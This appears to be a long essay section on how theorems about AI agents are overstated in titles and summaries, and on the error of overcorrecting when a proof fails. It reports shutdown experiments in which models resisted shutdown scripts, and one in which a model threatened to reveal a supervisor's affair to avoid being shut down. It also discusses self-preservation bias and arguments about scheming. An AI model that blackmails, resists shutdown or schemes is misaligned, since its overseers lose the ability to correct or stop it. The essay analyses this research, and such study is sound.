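How much data economists have also depends partly on effort. Coase thought firms were hard to understand mainly because economists had too little information about their contracts. In 1990 he organised a conference at which US government officials told economists what records their departments held and how to access them. The argument over bank capital continues despite plentiful data, partly because the two sides disagree about whose costs should count.

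## How overstated summaries arise and spread

Pfleiderer described how "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions" gets shortened to "Q shows that X". Summaries of theorems about agents drop the hypotheses in the same way, often starting with the paper's title.

### Titles without a quantifier

A *generic* is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "all", "most" or "some", for example "dogs bark". Generics tolerate exceptions, so a dog that never barks refutes "all dogs bark" but not "dogs bark". The title "Superintelligence cannot be contained" is a generic, so readers can take it to cover every case, while someone defending it against a counterexample can reply that it was only a general statement.

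In *Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (2019), Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% described results in generics. They also asked 1,578 online workers and undergraduates to judge findings, and these readers considered the findings more important when they were worded generically. Callanan, a co-author, explained the difference between specific and generic wording to UC Santa Cruz (2019) by contrasting "what the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "what 5-year-olds do".

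In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how different groups read such sentences. They showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees conclusions from psychology and medicine, each in generic, past-tense or hedged form. Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, and rated past-tense versions about 0.36 points lower than generics. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, although those groups were small. If mathematics is similar, an engineer may read a title in decision theory much as a layperson would.

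These studies are about findings from samples, where readers may apply a result about a few hundred people to everybody. A theorem has no sample and covers everything that satisfies its hypotheses, so a generic sentence can state it exactly, as "multiples of ten are divisible by five" does. Readers go wrong when they apply the theorem to cases outside its hypotheses. The studies make it plausible that readers also interpret the titles of theorems too broadly, but they don't show how often.

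### "Every good regulator"

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), one of the most cited titles in the study of control systems, uses the wrong quantifier, "every". In the paper, a regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome's *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability, is as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

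Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at 20°C. On hot days she opens the vents, on mild days she does nothing, and on cold days she turns on either a gas heater or an electric one, which work equally well. Conant and Ashby's proof has two steps. First, if she sometimes took actions on cold days that led to different temperatures, she could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to whichever of those temperatures is more common overall. So for the best regulators, every action they take in a given state has the same outcome. Second, she can therefore pick just one of those actions for each state without regulating the temperature any worse. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns one action to each state of the system, a model.

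A gardener who tosses a coin to choose a heater regulates the temperature perfectly without following a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby acknowledge immediately after their proof that not all optimal regulators are models, and they call those that aren't "unnecessarily complex". In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that the 1970 paper doesn't strictly prove what its title claims, even in its own terms.

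Three words in the title mean less in the proof than they do in ordinary English.

| Word | Ordinary sense | Sense in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Every | All regulators that work well | The simplest of the best ones |
| Good | Achieves something desirable | Makes the outcome as predictable as possible |
| Model | Represents how the system works | Assigns one action to each state |

A thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F, an example from the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, is "good" in this sense. The definition of "model" is equally weak. If a cellar stays at 12°C in all weather as long as its door is shut, the rule "keep the door shut" assigns one action to every state of the weather. That makes it a model of the weather by the paper's definition, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. John Wentworth (2021),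 in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it can't show that a regulator has to work that state out.

The abstract restores one condition, limiting the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". But it says these must be isomorphic with the system. Isomorphism usually means a one-to-one correspondence, whereas the gardener's rule could assign the same action to many states. The abstract also says that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, so far as the brain is "successful and efficient" in regulating for survival. A web page called *Every Good Regulator Must Be a Model* keeps the simplicity condition when it introduces the theorem, but its claim about the brain drops "efficient" and requires only that the brain keep its owner alive.

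### "General agents need world models"

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) criticised Conant and Ashby's result and proved a more substantial one. It defines a world model as an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The theorem's main assumption is that, when the agent is given any goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible. The environment must also be finite and fully visible to the agent, with rules that never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Under these assumptions, anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can calculate a world model. The approximation improves as n grows and as the agent gets closer to the best possible performance.

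The calculation uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. We let it choose between two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most six times, or it opens more than six times. The second is likelier, so the robot chooses it. If we change six to seven, the first becomes likelier, and the robot switches. We can infer from the switch that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, without testing the door ourselves. More pushes would narrow the range. A less reliable robot might choose wrongly when the two goals were nearly equally likely, which would make the estimate less certain.

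The word "need" suggests that the agent works by consulting a model. In their section on limitations, Richens and his co-authors write that the theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for anything such as planning. Similarly, a customer can calculate a shop's exchange rate if everything is labelled in both pounds and euros, even if the rate isn't written down anywhere in the shop. The preprint's current title, *General agents contain world models* (2025), is closer to what the theorem proves.

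The lay summary of *General agents need world models* is looser than either title. It concludes that "there is no capability without understanding" and that agents can't do things without learning an accurate model of the task. The paper's second theorem contradicts this by describing an agent that performs as well as possible on immediate, one-step goals but whose policy reveals almost nothing about the transition probabilities. The paper also declines, in its limitations section, to make deeper claims about what an agent knows, so it doesn't support a strong reading of "understanding". A blog post about the paper is titled *No World Model, No General AI*, although its text gives the theorem's condition on failure rates.

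The conclusion may hold more widely than the theorem. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. A reader who ignored the "fully visible" condition in 2025 went beyond what had been proved, but the 2026 paper supports part of what that reader believed.

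### Abstracts, press releases and machine summaries

Most people who hear about a theorem read only a short account of it, and each person who shortens the account may drop a condition, as press officers and reporters did when they announced the containment theorem. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues studied this process in health research by comparing 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. About a third of the releases made stronger causal claims than the papers did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. This is a correlation, and press officers and journalists may be prone to exaggerate the same findings independently. But the study does show that much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases.

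Language models now write many summaries. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined nearly 5,000 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries written by people. Peters and colleagues later tested two leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, alongside the human readers in the study described above. Both models rated generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did. When asked which wording would best report a medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek, like people, mostly preferred "this study suggests".

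Choosing between four sentences is easier than summarising a proof, and neither study included a theorem. A model summarising the power-seeking theorems could avoid every generic statement and still fail to recognise that "most reward functions" refers to rearrangements within an orbit.

### Proofs that few readers check

According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Conant and Ashby's paper has been cited over 1,700 times and is notoriously hard to read, with non-standard notation and a lot of jargon. The mathematician John Baez got stuck in it and worked out his own guess at what the theorem should be. But the difficulty of the proof only partly explains the overstated summaries, because the theorem is a single sentence and Conant and Ashby admit in plain English that some optimal regulators are not models. Anyone who read that admission could see that the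 "every" in the paper's title was wrong.

Readers often judge a mathematical claim by how many people repeat it. In the comments on the same explanation, one person was astonished by how weak the theorem was and asked whether anyone could confirm it. Another was satisfied because Wentworth's post gave the same statement, and two independent explanations were unlikely to share an error. That reasoning was reasonable and led to the right answer, but agreement is good evidence only when the sources checked the theorem separately. Far more sources repeated the false version, and many of them may have relied on the title.

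Wentworth proved a better theorem, which gives conditions under which a regulator really does have to store a model:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator has to remember the first.
- It remembers as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second round can set it many different tasks, enough that any difference in what it should believe after the first round matters for at least one of them.

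One commenter, who said they lacked the mathematics to evaluate the post, took it as close to a proof that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. Trained networks don't make perfect decisions or store only the information they need, so this conclusion needs a further premise connecting the result to them. The commenter did mention "plausible conditions" and asked for pushback.

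### How the coherence claim travelled

Thornley, who collected quotations of the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or else lose things they value, thinks it began with Stephen Omohundro's 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro gave his own derivation in an appendix and concluded that an agent can avoid vulnerabilities only if a utility function fits its preferences. For choices under uncertainty, he said he was simplifying an argument the economist Green published in 1987. According to Thornley, Green had assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except Independence, and had claimed "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for Independence. Omohundro's version left out Green's assumptions and caution about the result.

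In *The Basic AI Drives* the following year, Omohundro credited the result to economics. He wrote that, by the "remarkable" expected utility theorem, a system can always represent its preferences by a utility function unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources without benefit. Vulnerabilities are not part of the 1940s theorem. That claim came from a disputable argument in an appendix, but few readers would think to question it once it was attributed to a famous theorem.

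In *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*, Yudkowsky then based the claim on a large family of coherence theorems rather than one. He wrote that if nobody can see your behaviour as fitting the pattern of expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". He told readers that his own examples were not the "professional-grade" theorems, whose proofs are difficult, and he compared the theorems to spotlights that all point at the same structure. The comparison suggests that each theorem independently supports the claim, but their assumptions and conclusions differ. A page on Arbital lists four of them under one heading, although losses and dominated choices don't appear in two of them, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Cox's theorem.

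Later writers worked from the essay. One forum post, *Things To Take Away From The Essay*, summarises the theorems as showing, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or throws away resources. The post points out that Yudkowsky had not emphasised that some of the theorems don't take probabilities as given, but it does not mention Completeness. Critics repeated the claim too. In the 2018 post where he denied that coherence implies goals, Shah wrote that anyone who departs from the theory "must be executing a dominated strategy", and linked to an explanation. He was disputing a later step in the argument, so he had no need to question the first.

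Another post, *Money-pumping*, reverses a conditional within two sentences. It first says that you are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that you violate the axioms, which strictly means that people who satisfy the axioms are safe. It then adds, "in other words", that using other decision theories is "bad for your wealth", which means that people who violate the axioms are vulnerable. The collector with the egg and the album shows why the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

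A later post, *AGI Will Have Learnt Utility Functions*, leaves out almost all of the mathematics. It credits "coherence theories" from the early days of game theory with showing that an agent is "exploitable in some sense" if it has no consistent utility function. A reader who wanted to check this would not know which theorem to look up.

Thornley chose these quotations to illustrate an error, so they don't show how common it was. Shah's point that a sentence in English can't list every condition is a fair defence of any one quotation, but less convincing for the whole series, in which writer after writer left out the same condition.

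Researchers have measured similar patterns in medicine. In 2009 Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers that discussed whether a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease damages muscle in people with a particular muscle disease. The papers tended not to cite contrary findings. Those with no data of their own made the claim look much better supported, and some presented a conjecture as fact when they cited it. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined 28 studies of how accurately medical articles describe the sources they cite. About 25% of the descriptions were wrong, and about 12% were seriously wrong. A larger review by the same pair later put the overall error rate closer to 17%.

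These rates do not transfer to theorems, because checkers in medicine compare a sentence with the result it cites, and many statements of the coherence claim cite no particular theorem. Greenberg's method uses only the citations, so it would be easier to apply. The coherence quotations contain at least one of his patterns, since Omohundro's argument came to be presented as an established theorem without anyone adding a proof.

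### Corrections that arrive late

A correction reaches people who read the new version, but earlier citations still point to the old one. Richens and his co-authors changed "need" to "contain" in their preprint's title, but the version in the conference proceedings still has "need", and anyone who cites the published paper has to use that title. Turner's forum post had been public for about a year when he replaced "Provably" with "Often" in its title.

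Some corrections appear many years after the original paper. Virgo and colleagues credit two blog posts, by Baez in 2016 and Wentworth in 2021, with pointing out the flaw in Conant and Ashby's title. Baez's post came 46 years after the paper, even though Conant and Ashby had written in their introduction that the title needed essential qualifications. Thornley's post came about 15 years after Omohundro's papers.

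Warnings also get lost when people quote a page. A page on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group, says that an entity that violates the axioms is susceptible to losing things it values, but a notice on the page says it is an initial version still under review. Arbital's page on coherence theorems has a notice that nobody has assessed its quality. Thornley reproduced both notices, but someone who quoted only the AI Impacts sentence would make it look more authoritative than intended.

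### Who gains from a stronger claim

Authors want people to read their work, and readers in DeJesus and colleagues' study thought findings were more important when they were stated as generics. But exaggeration may gain authors less than they expect. In Peters and colleagues' study, people found past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generics, and Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more news coverage.

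Conant and Ashby's title appealed to readers who had to justify building models. An engineer who spent months modelling an airport's traffic might have worried that a sponsor would call the work a waste of money. Conant and Ashby promised to relieve this "nagging fear" with a rigorous theorem justifying such work. Coherence and power-seeking theorems offer a similar benefit to people who warn about AI, because a proof is harder to dismiss than a guess about future machines. An advocate can sincerely repeat an overstated version, since people seldom check for missing conditions in a result they already believe.

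Outsiders can also find it hard to challenge a claim about mathematics. In a published conversation with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky complained about people who look up a theorem, find that it requires infinitely many choices, and ask how it can be relevant. He thought they made this mistake because they hadn't done enough exercises. He may have been right about that condition, since some conditions in representation theorems are technical conveniences. But someone who objected to Completeness, which is not a mere convenience, could easily have received the same answer.

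Critics also benefit from strong versions, which are easier to refute and make the refutation look more important. Wentworth wrote that Conant and Ashby's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper, which is more memorable than complaining that they omitted the word "simplest". Habryka accused Thornley of attacking an extreme position that nobody held, and pointed out that many of the quotations in Thornley's appendix were hedged. In one, Grace says that agents who don't maximise expected utility will make worse choices "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". Thornley replied that he was disputing only the weaker claim that such situations exist for every agent of this kind.

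## Rejecting a conclusion because a theorem does not apply

A critic who shows that a theorem does not cover AI systems may go on to claim that its conclusion is false of them. This is *overcorrection*: treating a conclusion as refuted because a theorem cited for it does not apply. It has the form of an old fallacy called denying the antecedent:

1. If A, then B.
2. A is false.
3. Therefore, B is false.

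Anyone who reasons this way will conclude that 15 isn't divisible by 5, because it doesn't end in 0.

Few people make this mistake about 15, because they can do the division. It is easier to make about future AI systems, because a theorem may be the only argument a reader has heard. Someone who reads that mathematicians proved AI will resist shutdown, and then learns that they didn't, may conclude that AI won't resist. Admati and Hellwig accused the banks' defenders of the same mistake in the dispute over bank capital.

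### What losing a proof does to a probability

Suppose Maya wants to know whether a certain kind of AI will resist shutdown. She hears of a theorem which concludes that it will, and she is 93% sure that this kind of AI satisfies the hypotheses. If it doesn't, she will go by her other evidence, which makes resistance 30% likely. Her overall probability is

0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.30 ≈ 0.95.

A critic then convinces her that one of the hypotheses fails. Her probability should drop to 30%, and an advocate who stays at 95% is also making a mistake. But it should not drop to 5%, which would mean being 95% sure that the AI won't resist. To get from 30% to 5%, she would need further evidence that was about eight times as likely if the AI accepts shutdown as if it resists.

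A critic might reply that Maya should end up below 30%, because a claim long advertised as proved should lose credibility when the proof no longer supports it. This can be right if her other evidence depended on the proof. For example, she might have raised her estimate from 20% to 30% because experts take the risk seriously. If those experts were relying on the theorem, she should go back to 20%.

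A failed search for a sound argument can also justify lowering confidence in the conclusion. Suppose years of searching would have had an even chance of success if the conclusion were true, and no chance if it were false. If the search finds nothing, Maya's 30% falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. But people who think they already have a proof have little reason to look for a better argument, so the years in which writers cited coherence theorems are weaker evidence than the same number of years spent searching.

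The advocates' mistake also gives Maya a reason to check anything else she believes because they said so. It has no bearing on experiments that other people can repeat.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are necessary for its conclusion as well as sufficient. A critic is therefore right to say that if an AI's preferences over lotteries are incomplete, no single utility function can represent them as maximising expected utility.

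Incomplete preferences do not make an AI safe, however. Suppose an AI has a preferential gap between curing malaria and proving theorems. More computers would help with either, so it can strictly prefer having more computers to having fewer, and it might try to take someone else's. Thornley's shutdown proposal needs gaps between being shut down and carrying on, but an AI could have gaps only elsewhere.

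The power-seeking theorems give only sufficient conditions. They describe situations in which most goals favour keeping options open, but they don't settle other cases, such as a game of Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost. Similarly, trained systems rarely follow optimal policies, but that doesn't show that they won't seek power. A computer worm, for example, spreads from machine to machine by following a few fixed instructions, without a reward function or anything else resembling a goal.

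A failed hypothesis matters more when informal arguments for the same conclusion also depend on it. If AI systems don't follow optimal policies, Maya can still point out that money and computers are useful to almost anyone trying to achieve something. But if AI systems have no goals, that observation doesn't support her conclusion either, and her 30% should fall. So Shah's advice to argue separately for the premise that AI will have goals was good advice for both sides.

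### Reasons to expect goals

In their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) treat the usefulness of goals as a separate argument from coherence. They cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that systems with goals are well suited to complex real-world tasks. Developers might therefore build such systems deliberately, or training might produce them unintentionally. Eric Drexler has replied that advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind is both possible and desirable. Bales and his co-authors advise readers to take the arguments for catastrophe as aiming at "plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". An argument with that aim is only slightly weakened when a theorem turns out not to apply.

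In 2021 Grace defended a version of the coherence argument without claiming that its conclusion was certain. She accepted Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but thought this showed only what is logically possible, and that what matters is how likely different kinds of behaviour are.

One of her examples is an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 by accepting a restriction to evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 for a membership that offers less than the $5 one. If the program really cares about money and the quality of the membership, it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. Its developers also have a reason to change it, and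 less wasteful programs may outcompete it.

Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system better at pursuing its existing goals, which would at least weakly increase the risk. She does not conclude that advanced AI will have dangerous goals, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still have inconsistent preferences in Allais's example.

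This argument needs only some waste and someone able to correct it, not a coherence theorem. It gives less reason to expect complete preferences. Grace also describes a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of exactly twelve than to develop a bizarre new preference. But if the creature plans ahead as Thornley's collector does, it wastes nothing, so this argument gives it no reason to settle on a single price.

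Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that attempts to become more coherent can also fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it lowers its value for oranges to match pears, its preferences still run in a circle. She also doubts that the market will always reward coherence, since employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. She considers the strength of all these pressures an empirical question.

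### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers do not need a theorem to test whether AI models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4, an Anthropic model, had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad regards a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models maths problems, each fetched by running a command. Partway through, they told the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

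An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same kind of test. The investigators concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job, and it stopped resisting when they made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, they also eliminated resistance in three leading models by strengthening the instruction and explaining that the way to comply was to keep running the command. Telling the models they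 were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system also eliminated resistance, although it would have given a model that valued its own survival more reason to resist.

One of the researchers who ran the original experiments agreed that the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete tasks, and said the team had never claimed otherwise. This explanation is evidence against the agent valuing survival for its own sake, but it is consistent with instrumental convergence, according to which an agent avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. The results also suggest that clear instructions can override the tendency to avoid shutdown, at least when little is at stake.

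Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He objects to drawing conclusions about catastrophe from one study of one task in which no model could do significant harm, especially since most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He asks for more evidence and does not conclude that AI will accept shutdown, so he isn't overcorrecting.

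*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that avoids the problem of conflicting instructions. The test gives a model performance figures for an existing AI system and a proposed replacement, and asks whether to replace the existing one. The model answers both as the existing system, which faces termination, and as the proposed replacement, with the same figures in each role. The *self-preservation rate* is how often the model recommends keeping the existing system in the first role but replacing it in the second. The bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%. Because the figures are the same in both roles, they can't explain the reversal. But the model may be arguing for the side it was given, and recommending that a system stay in use is much less serious than sabotaging a shutdown.

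Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested the models might be imitating a human instinct to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to work out that survival would serve its goals. So even if a critic showed that no power-seeking theorem applies to current models, that would be no reason to think these causes are absent.

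In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI. They rated each study on whether it measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and had findings that would generalise to real use. No study did well on the last criterion.

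The review's overall rating for loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Self-preservation received the same rating. The two studies of whether models can copy themselves to other machines had conflicting results, and the strongest study of whether models understand their own situation was evidence against it. The review probably overrepresents striking positive results, because its authors chose studies partly for their influence. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it predates the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

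Uuk and his co-authors say that their findings do not disconfirm the theoretical arguments, partly because the predicted behaviour may emerge only in more capable systems. This is a fair warning against overcorrection, but it also limits what advocates can claim, because if a theory makes no prediction about current models, then resistance in current models can't confirm it.

### Amodei on "definitive proof"

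Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people who think AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He thinks the argument has many hidden assumptions, including that an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal.

Amodei goes on to defend a more moderate version of the argument, so quoting this alone could make him seem to dismiss the risk. He argues that as AI systems become more capable, some of their behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some of it will be destructive. He calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability plausible and "a recipe for existential danger". He has moved from certainty to plausibility, which is reasonable when a proof turns out not to apply.

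*On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several objections. Yudkowsky denied that the case for worry assumes a single goal. He said a superintelligence wanting paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous as one wanting only paperclips, and that one goal is easier to explain. This answers Amodei's point about the number of goals, but Amodei also questioned whether AI will pursue its goals by consistently calculating consequences. Mowshowitz replied that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also see reasons to gain power, though it might do so within its rules. The danger from such an AI would depend on what the rules forbid and how reliably it follows them.

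Harlan Stewart, another critic, accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks developers should have to show that their work will not destroy the world, whereas Amodei's approach requires definitive proof that it will before anyone changes course. They disagree about what to do while the probability is uncertain. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, without needing proof that it would crash.

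Stewart's description is too strong, since Amodei supports some government regulation without such a proof. But he does say that some of the people he criticises called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Stewart also complained that Amodei had not said which critics he meant. That makes it hard to check whether any of them mistook the argument for a proof.

### The dispute over counting arguments

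A *counting argument* infers that an AI will probably have some property because most possible AIs have it. Carlsmith used one in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. He argued that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. He concluded that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

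Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope replied in 2024 with AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They used the network that learned to add four-digit numbers to show that the same reasoning wrongly predicts failure on new data. Networks that fail this way do exist, but ordinary training can avoid them. In one experiment, researchers found networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%.

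Defenders replied in the comments that a counting argument should give more weight to the possibilities that training favours, such as simpler ones. A weighted count can correctly predict that networks will succeed on new data and may still predict scheming, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its real goal was. This answers the comparison with failed networks, but the conclusion now depends on the weights, which nobody knows well.

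Another commenter returned to CoinRun, the game where an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training levels fixed the problem. This is encouraging evidence about correcting mistaken goals, although the CoinRun agent was far too simple to scheme.

In his own reply, Carlsmith imagined a man called Bob who ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. Suppose we then learn that Bob recently went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but that mistake is little evidence about where he ate. Similarly, training avoids networks that fail on new data, but this does not show that it avoids schemers unless something connects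 the two. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was not rigorous, and said that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh it.

Belrose and Pope come closer to overcorrecting than Amodei or Thorstad. After rejecting the main arguments for scheming, they conclude that the probability that it arises spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Rejecting arguments for a claim justifies such a low figure only if the claim was that unlikely to begin with. The claim that a particular neighbour is a spy meets this condition, but the dispute is partly about whether scheming does.

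They also give some direct evidence, so they are not simply denying the antecedent. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. But they present this evidence very briefly and leave the details for a later post, so it gives little support for odds of a thousand to one.

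Turner criticised the same counting argument in 2024 but drew a more careful conclusion. He said he had removed a common reason to expect scheming, but had not proved scheming impossible and was not arguing that alignment would be easy. He added that the probability of scheming drops substantially without the counting argument. How far a reader should lower their own estimate depends on their other reasons for expecting scheming.

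## How to state what a formal result about AI shows

A few more words would make most overstated summaries accurate, but finding the right ones takes some checking. A good example to practise on is a September 2026 theorem, proved by a team of OpenAI's AI agents, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do, on one important condition.

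The procedure has nine steps:

1. Find the numbered statement. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* it is Theorem 1.1, on the first page.
2. List its hypotheses, including any in the definitions. The fluid is three-dimensional, incompressible and viscous. It starts at rest, and an outside force acts on it in a limited region for a limited time. The force is smooth, which by definition means that it has no jumps or kinks, and neither do its rates of change. (The proof constructs the force, so strictly it belongs to the conclusion, but a summary still has to mention it.)
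3. Mark the quantifiers. For every viscosity, *some* force makes the fluid's speed grow without limit. The theorem does not cover every force, or even most.
4. Translate the technical words. "Blowup" means that the fluid's top speed passes every limit before a fixed moment. Nothing explodes, and the total kinetic energy stays bounded.
5. Write out each bridging premise with the evidence for it. A claim about real water needs the premise that the equations still describe water at enormous speeds. The evidence is against this. The equations ignore individual molecules, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) points out that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast.
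6. Try the smallest counterexample to the strong reading. Someone might think the theorem means that a fluid at rest can blow up unaided. But a fluid at rest with no force acting on it stays at rest.
7. Put the hypothesis that matters most into the summary sentence. "With an outside force" is not enough here, because any incompressible flow fits the equations if we can choose whatever force makes up the difference. The hard part was finding a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth, so the summary should include "under a smooth outside force".
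8. Read the title and abstract alone. Neither of OpenAI's mentions the force. An expert could infer it from the words "starts from rest", but few other readers would.
9. Say what follows if a hypothesis fails. If there is no outside force, this theorem leaves the question open.

### With and without an outside force

Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also relied heavily on AI, answered that open question in November. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao 2026) lists their result as blowup for the "unforced" equations. Their theorem is stronger than the September result, which roughly follows from it. Given a flow that blows up by itself, we could smoothly stir a still fluid into that flow and then stop stirring. No equally simple trick turns a forced blowup into an unforced one.

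The official prize problem also separates the two cases. Statement A is that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. Statement C is that some smooth force and starting motion lead to a breakdown. Both could have been true, so OpenAI could resolve the prize problem by proving C without showing that A was false. A September headline announcing that fluids can blow up on their own would have overstated the result. It would still overstate OpenAI's theorem today, although Alpöge and Buckmaster have since proved the headline's claim.

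The condition also matters for credit. For the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, Alpöge and Buckmaster first proved blowup with a force, and OpenAI's agents proved it without one. OpenAI acknowledged that the forced result came first and noted that the two theorems were different. Reporting that both teams had "solved Euler" would hide this difference. One word can be enough to state the condition. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the September result as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among theorems that people have put into computer-checkable form.

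### Three sentences about AI

The same steps give accurate versions of the claims about coherence, power-seeking and containment. Each sentence in the table is meant to follow the words "mathematicians have proved that".

| Subject | Too weak | Accurate | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | a utility function can describe some agents' preferences | if an agent can compare every pair of gambles, and its preferences satisfy three other axioms, we can describe it as maximising expected utility | any agent that does not maximise expected utility will throw away resources |
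| Power-seeking | some goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown | if a perfect planner in a finite model cares only about the long run, and can be sure of settling in any of several states, one of them "off", then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour staying on as favour shutdown | advanced AI will resist being switched off |
| Containment | some programs are hard to predict | no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people | nobody can control superintelligent AI |

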